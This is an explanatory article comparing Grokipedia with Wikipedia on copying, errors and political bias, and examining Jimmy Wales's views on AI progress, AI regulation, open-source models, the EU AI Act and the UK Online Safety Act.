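*What did Elon change* (2025), a comparison of Grokipedia and Wikipedia, counted 885,279 Grokipedia entries at launch, when English Wikipedia had more than seven million. Grok, xAI's language model, writes and checks the articles. Readers cannot edit them, but they can log in and suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. A February 2026 analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that Grok had begun to make most of the suggestions itself, so it was often approving its own proposals.

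Much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia. Musk said four days after the launch that this was deliberate and that his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and change their content. Some entries were almost word-for-word copies, with a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia under its Creative Commons licence. *What did Elon change* found that entries with this licence were on average 90 percent similar to the matching Wikipedia articles, and the others 77 percent similar. These scores do not measure the share of copied sentences, since articles written independently about the same subject would also be similar.

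Wikipedia's licence allows this kind of competition if the copier follows its conditions. It is less clear whether the entries without the notice comply, because xAI publishes them under its own licence, which restricts commercial reuse. If Grok adapted one of them from Wikipedia's wording, ShareAlike would require the Creative Commons licence. That requirement would not apply if Grok took only facts, which copyright does not protect.

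Small changes to a copied article can also introduce errors. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, found that Grokipedia's entry on the Canadian singer Feist matched Wikipedia's apart from one extra line, which said that Feist's father died in May 2021 and cited an article from 2017.

Around the time of Grokipedia's launch, Wales had predicted "massive errors", for the same reason that he rejects AI-written articles on Wikipedia. In January 2026 he told the Associated Press that a lot of Grokipedia was regurgitated Wikipedia, and that it got worse on more obscure topics. At the New Delhi summit in February he called it "a cartoon imitation of an encyclopedia".

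The similarity scores support his remark about regurgitation. His claim about errors has less evidence behind it, mostly examples that journalists and the subjects of entries have found. Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, found two entries about himself, one of which merged his career with that of a baseball coach of the same name. But in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) also argues that Wikipedia could learn from the site, because Grok is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet. He thought the criticism section in his own entry gave it some balance.

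Grokipedia then stopped changing for about five months, during which readers had no way to correct its pages themselves. Researchers writing for the legal site Lawfare found that it had stopped reviewing suggested edits in April 2026, as Techdirt's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* (2026) reported. They tested it with an easy correction, that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had sold shares to the public on 12 June. The SpaceX entry did not mention the sale, and other users' requests to add it were still waiting. The site had about 5.9 million pages by then, according to Techdirt. Updates resumed in September, as CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported, and version 0.3 appeared at the end of that month.

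In January 2026 The Guardian found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was citing Grokipedia in answers. Wikipedia's editors have deprecated Grokipedia as a source, partly because it copies Wikipedia, so citing it would be circular.

### Is Grokipedia more neutral?

*What did Elon change* also compared the two encyclopedias' sources. Grokipedia cited twice as many, but a smaller share of them were reliable and a larger share unreliable. It cited the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither. Those citations are a tiny fraction of the total, so the overall shares are more informative. One of the study's two reliability scales came from Wikipedia's editors, who Musk says misjudge sources, so the second scale is important to the result.

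A later study, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), looked directly at political slant. It collected both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. It used experts' existing ratings of each politician's party on nine scales, such as economic policy and immigration. Four language models (Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral) rated every article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour.

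The models rated 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7 percent of Wikipedia's. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. Both encyclopedias tended to give flattering accounts of politicians. Grokipedia's were especially flattering to those on the economic right and less so to social liberals, whom Wikipedia favoured.

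The percentages depend heavily on the choice of judges, since DeepSeek rated 86.9 percent of the articles neutral and Claude only 25 percent. The ranking is more dependable because all four models produced the same one. Vlahos and colleagues had based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's rule, so they repeated the test without that definition on 100 pairs of articles, and 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same. This makes it unlikely that the wording of the instructions caused the result. But language models learn from Wikipedia and may have learned to treat its tone as neutral. The study tested version 0.2 of Grokipedia, before the September 2026 update.

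These results count against Musk's claim that Grokipedia is more neutral, but they partly support his complaint about Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues also cite earlier research that found a mild to moderate tendency for Wikipedia to describe public figures on the right more negatively than those on the left. This could come from biased editors, biased sources or differences in what those figures did, and measuring the tone of articles cannot distinguish between these explanations.

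### Critics inside Wikipedia

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other founder, has made the most detailed case for reform. In his "Nine Theses" of September 2025, he argued that Wikipedia had abandoned its original idea of neutrality for a viewpoint he calls globalist, academic, secular and progressive. He wanted editors to abolish what he calls source blacklists and allow competing articles on the same subject. He also proposed that the public rate articles, that the most powerful editors reveal their names, and that an elected legislature make the rules.

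Some of these ideas would help outsiders check the editors' work. Public ratings, for example, could show which articles people of different political views distrust. Competing articles would have a bigger drawback, because rival groups could each write their own version and ignore the others instead of having to argue over the same sentences.

In 2026 Sanger tried to start a group on Wikipedia for "intellectual diversity", and editors banned him. Britta Gustafson, who has edited since Wikipedia's first months, defended the ban in Techdirt. She said the proposal was allowed, but that Sanger had broken the rules for fair discussion, partly by trying to recruit his followers to change Wikipedia's policies. She conceded that many of the moderately controversial articles she edits have "glaring gaps" in verifiability and neutrality. She thinks fixing them takes careful research and patience,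 and enough volunteers.

Wales has also raised concerns about bias on Wikipedia himself. In November 2025, he objected to the article "Gaza genocide" for stating the genocide as fact and called it a particularly bad example of a wider problem. Editors replied that they had reached the wording after long discussion and that it followed the weight of opinion among genocide scholars and human rights bodies. They said that putting government denials on the same level would create a false balance.

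Both sides appealed to the same neutrality rule but disagreed about whose views should count most. If academic specialists count most, an article can state their majority view as fact, as Wikipedia does about the Moon. Wales gave more weight to disagreement among governments and legal bodies, partly because genocide is a legal charge as well as a scholarly description. Studies that score articles for tone cannot settle the question, because the scorer must first decide which sources should count most.

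## AI risk, open-source AI and regulation

Wales mostly discusses AI in relation to Wikipedia, but interviewers have also asked him how capable the technology will become and whether governments can control it. In 2023 he said confidently that superhuman AI was decades away and that regulation would not work. He has since become less definite about the timing. His recent complaints about regulation are mostly about online speech laws, which raise different issues from AI safety rules.

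### Wales's expectations of AI

In November 2023, at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon, Wales warned against "really lazy alarmism" about AI, as quoted by Axios. *Elon Musk's X is 'not really a great source of truth'* (Marioni, 2023) reports that he used eBay as an example. In its early days, people worried that someone was selling a gun or a baby there. Then users learned to report such listings, eBay took them down, and the excitement passed. The comparison suits harms that people can notice and reverse, but it is less reassuring about something like an engineered disease, which nobody can remove the way eBay removes a listing.

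Wales also said in Lisbon that people would keep an edge over AI for at least 20 or 30 years. Tom's Guide's *Wikipedia founder warns against relying on ChatGPT* quotes him saying the combined computing power of the brains writing Wikipedia "far outstrips" what any company could do with language models. That comparison doesn't help much in estimating when people would lose their edge, because a machine could match one expert long before it matched tens of thousands of people together.

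Later that month he gave the news site Euronews Next a longer estimate. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Founder Says ChatGPT-4 Is Terrible At Writing Wikipedia Articles* (2023), he thought superhuman AI would probably take at least fifty years. The original headline, preserved in One News Page's *Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales says AI is a ‘mess’ now*, omits "at least" and reads AI "can become superhuman in 50 years". These are journalists' paraphrases, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. The two estimates are compatible if Wales meant that AI would first match people and surpass them a few decades later.

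He had sounded less sure in September 2023, when he discussed the "singularity", a point at which technological progress becomes uncontrollable and irreversible. "I don't think it's that close," he said, but he added that technology had surprised him many times (Davies, 2023, *AI doesn't herald the end of Wikipedia, says founder*). He asked whether people should take axes to their computers, and answered "I don't know".

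Around autumn 2025 Wales told Big Think that language models had "at least temporarily hit a wall in terms of scaling". Scaling means improving a model by training it with more data and computing power. He thought the latest models were only slightly better than earlier ones and that further progress needed new breakthroughs, but he declined to call the technology a dead end. The Daily Star's *WIKIPEDAI* (2025) reports that in October 2025 he also said he could not rule out AI writing full Wikipedia pages within five years, though he considered the idea "far-fetched" at the time.

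Wales was much more enthusiastic about AI in science. His friend Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A protein's shape affects what it does and which drugs can attach to it, so good predictions save researchers a lot of laboratory work. Wales told Big Think that AlphaFold would save millions of lives in the coming decade. That timeline is optimistic, because a drug that starts with an AlphaFold prediction still needs years of clinical trials. In 2023 he had given a longer timeline for AI, telling the Lex Fridman Podcast that the next 50 years might bring solutions to some very old health problems, and that climate change might turn out to be "not that hard".

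AI advanced quickly in the year after the Big Think interview, so if language models did hit a wall in 2025, they soon got past it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

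These results make it hard to defend the claim that humans will keep a general lead until 2043 or later (20 or 30 years from 2023). They do not address Wales's complaint about hallucination, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof but has no comparable way to check the name of a pop star's cousin.

Current forecasts are also much shorter than his. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. The forecasters define their milestones differently, and any of them may be wrong. But even Erdil's median is earlier than any date Wales's estimates imply, and more than thirty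 years before 2073, the end of his fifty years.

Wales seems to have stopped giving dates. According to the notes for an April 2026 episode of *Agents Of Tech*, a WebsEdge video podcast, a host asked him whether superintelligence was close, and he replied that he was a tech geek and no expert on AI. He said he listened to Hassabis and to Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, who both thought it would take fundamental breakthroughs. He added that they might be wrong and that things were moving pretty quickly. This is more cautious than his 2023 estimates, but he did not withdraw them. He gave no new estimate then or in his August 2026 interview with Thoma.

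Wales does not say in any of these interviews how likely he thinks AI is to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control (existential risk). He comes closest on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, where he mentions experts' warnings and says "I'm not that worried, but I'm a pathological optimist". The danger he then describes is spam that uses details from someone's LinkedIn profile to get past filters. He later told Big Think that he calls his optimism pathological because it can blind him to problems, and that he likes to work with people who are better at worrying. By his own account, his lack of worry is not much evidence that the experts are wrong.

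### The argument that nobody can regulate AI

Wales made his fullest case against regulation in September 2023, in the BBC's *Is it possible to regulate artificial intelligence?* It has four steps:

1. The basic software for building AI is freely available across the internet.
2. Outside the big technology companies, "tens of thousands of individual developers" are building on it.
3. No regulator can reach them all.
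4. Therefore it is "magical thinking" to believe that regulation can keep AI under control.

Wales thought politicians and international bodies overestimated the role of companies such as Google and often had a poor understanding of how the internet works. He said asking the United Nations to regulate AI was like asking it to regulate Photoshop.

The first two steps were sound in 2023 and still are. The developers are also spread across many countries. Speed's *Wikipedia co-founder warns that the USA could run away with AI development* cites 2022 figures in which India accounted for 23 percent of contributions to public AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, the United States and the European Union for 14 percent each, and Britain for 4 percent. No single government could supervise more than a minority of this work.

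The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth, where Wales assumes that a regulator must reach everyone to achieve anything. Aviation authorities make airliners safer without inspecting every model aeroplane. The AI equivalents of airliners are frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, which only a few companies have the computing power to train. These companies usually run the models on their own servers, so they can cut off access at any time.

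On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government could easily compel Anthropic to act, though this does not show whether the withdrawal made anyone safer.

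Open-weight models are much harder to control. Their developers publish the numerical settings that training produces, so anyone with a suitable computer can run the model without permission. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from China and trail the most advanced models by only months. If a government kept a dangerous ability out of an American company's product, a model with a similar ability could soon be free to download.

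In PoliticsHome's late 2025 interview *Wikipedia's Jimmy Wales Warns Of "Political Showdown" With UK Government*, Wales predicted that within a few years many laptops would run a "decent local AI model", as his own already did. Models that fit on a laptop are usually much less capable than frontier models, but they may be good enough for some kinds of misuse.

Even so, most of the developers Wales had in mind start from a model that a large organisation trained. An early example is Meta's language model LLaMA, which somebody leaked in 2023 after the company gave it to selected researchers. Lwin (2023), in *OpenUK launches “AI Openness” report, finds potential for UK leadership*, dates a wave of open models from that leak. After it, a regulator would have had to find everyone with a copy instead of dealing with one company. Rules for open-weight models therefore have to work before release,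 and for the best current ones that would need the Chinese government's cooperation.

Other people quoted in the BBC article disagreed about whether partial control is worth having. Pierre Haren, a former IBM researcher, thought regulation would fail because countries such as North Korea and Iran would ignore it. Reinhard Scholl, a physicist who founded the UN's AI for Good programme, called the need for regulation "a no-brainer". He said a physicist who knows in theory how to build a nuclear bomb would still find it very difficult in practice, but someone using AI to design a biological weapon would need to know less.

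Scholl's example is a good reason to want even rules that some people would get around. If ten thousand people would misuse a model that gave usable help with such a weapon, safeguards that stopped all but ten of them would greatly reduce the danger. It would still be serious, since one success could kill a great many people. Delaying the spread of this ability by several months would also give governments time to prepare, for example by tightening checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

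The Photoshop comparison has a similar problem, because a faked photograph may ruin someone's reputation but cannot start an epidemic. Supporters of regulation use other comparisons. Rao (2026) reports in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* that one of the scientists known as the godfathers of AI wanted governments to treat AI like other critical technologies, such as medicine or aviation. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme told the BBC in 2023 that he favoured a body like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which has 193 member countries.

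So far Wales has been right that the UN would not become an effective regulator of AI. In July 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres convened the Security Council's first meeting on the dangers of AI, and then set up an advisory body to study global rules. On 23 November 2026 he was still asking countries to agree on a global framework, now with a one-year deadline and independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). But the delay does not confirm Wales's explanation, because governments that compete over AI might fail to agree on rules even if only five companies could build it.

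### Open-source AI and the EU's AI Act

Wales's sympathy for open-source AI follows from Wikipedia's history. "We come from the free software world; open-source ethos," he said in Lisbon, in a talk that Web Summit (2023) summarised. He also has a practical reason. According to IBTimes UK, he warned that an organisation takes a serious risk when it builds its work around "a technology that's controlled by someone else", because the owner may change direction. An organisation with its own copy of an open model can keep using it whatever the developer does. Wales told Euronews Next that Wikipedia would be willing to work with an open-source AI company if its technology was free to use and fitted Wikipedia's principles.

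Privacy is another advantage of running a model locally. Wales told PoliticsHome that he was wary of all cloud services and would never trust an AI based in China with his data. A model on his own laptop can answer questions without sending them anywhere. This holds even for a Chinese open-weight model, so his objection applies more to Chinese online services than to Chinese models.

In July 2023 Wales appeared at a roundtable with OpenUK, a non-profit that represents Britain's open-technology sector. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which he called "a classic European attempt to regulate" that would "completely leave Europe behind the US". Amanda Brock, OpenUK's chief executive, said the draft was too detailed and that its exclusions for open-source software "don't go far enough". Speed reports that Wales agreed with her call for flexible legislation that could change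 as AI did.

Two months before he told the BBC that control was magical thinking, Wales took a milder position in a written statement for OpenUK. He argued that openness makes building things easier, faster and more efficient, but that AI "has its own considerations". He also asked industry, government and individuals to collaborate, so he apparently saw a useful role for government.

The final Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, partly addresses Brock's objection. It exempts developers from preparing technical documentation for a general-purpose model if they release it under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source systems lose their broader exemption if someone uses them for a purpose that the Act bans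 or classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications.

The exemption from documentation also does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, which costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, even if they give the models away. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies somebody else's model generally takes on the duties of a model developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

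Most of the tens of thousands of developers Wales refers to therefore fall outside the heaviest rules. The EU has concentrated on the few organisations that train the largest models instead of trying to supervise every developer. This approach addresses his practical objection better than the draft did, although a small company may still need a lawyer to work out which rules apply to it.

His prediction about Europe is harder to judge. American companies make the strongest public models as of December 2026, but they were also ahead in 2023, before the Act existed. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Europe also has less investment and computing power than the United States, so its position would probably be weak under lighter rules too.

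### The Online Safety Act and speech laws

Wales's dispute with the British government is about people and what they post, and has little to do with chatbots. The UK's Online Safety Act sets the strictest duties for "Category 1" services, which PoliticsHome describes as sites with more than seven million average monthly users who can share content with each other. Wikipedia fits this description. One of the duties is to let users filter out people who have not verified their identity.

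On a social network, a user who does this sees fewer posts from strangers, but on Wikipedia, people who disagree have to edit the same page. Wales said that under the Act he could win an argument over an article by blocking the other editor, who could then no longer edit or even read it. He told Ross Russell (2025), in *Wikipedia’s Jimmy Wales*, that Wikipedia would have to stop unverified editors from modifying content. Many editors use pseudonyms, and some live in Iran or Russia, where their safety may depend on anonymity.

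He also argued that Wikipedia does not have the problem the rule addresses, because the site immediately bans anyone who harasses people. That is too generous to Wikipedia, whose editors have complained of harassment for years. But filtering out unverified users would do little to stop the harassment, since harassers can verify their accounts too.

The Wikimedia Foundation challenged the rules in court and lost in summer 2025. Ofcom, the British regulator, had not yet decided whether Wikipedia belonged in Category 1, and the judge thought it "premature" to rule on whether the duties were proportionate. PoliticsHome calculated that Wikipedia could avoid the category only if it cut its British audience by about three-quarters or radically changed how the site works. Wales feared the Act might require Wikipedia to identify its users or check their ages, and said it would do neither. If the government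 wanted to block Wikipedia in response, he said, "Good luck with that". Wikipedia's refusal to give in to Turkey makes the threat believable, and few British politicians would want to explain to parents why their children could no longer use the site for homework.

Wales also objects to British policing of speech. He cited the comedy writer Graham Linehan, whom armed police arrested at an airport over posts about trans people, and Lucy Connolly, who went to prison for inciting racial hatred after the 2024 killings in Southport. He called Connolly's post "horrible and bad" but did not consider it a direct threat of violence. He accepts some limits on speech, including the existing bans on direct threats and revenge porn.

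Wales told the Guardian in November 2025 that the threats to the web were "not necessarily coming from AI". *Artificial intelligence and the future of Wikipedia* (2025) quotes the passage in which he said the bigger threat was "the rise of authoritarianism, governments, regulations", which make it harder for people to share ideas across borders. He has good evidence that governments can damage an open web, since China blocks Wikipedia and Russia censors it sporadically. His comparison covered only threats to the web and left out any danger that AI might pose to human life.

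"Regulations" also covers laws with very different effects. A law requiring AI companies to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon would not force Wikipedia to identify an editor in Tehran, so a person could support it and still oppose the Online Safety Act on principle. Wales objected to AI rules in 2023 mainly on the practical ground that they could not work. Whether that is true depends on who can build the most dangerous models, which has no bearing on his defence of anonymous editors.
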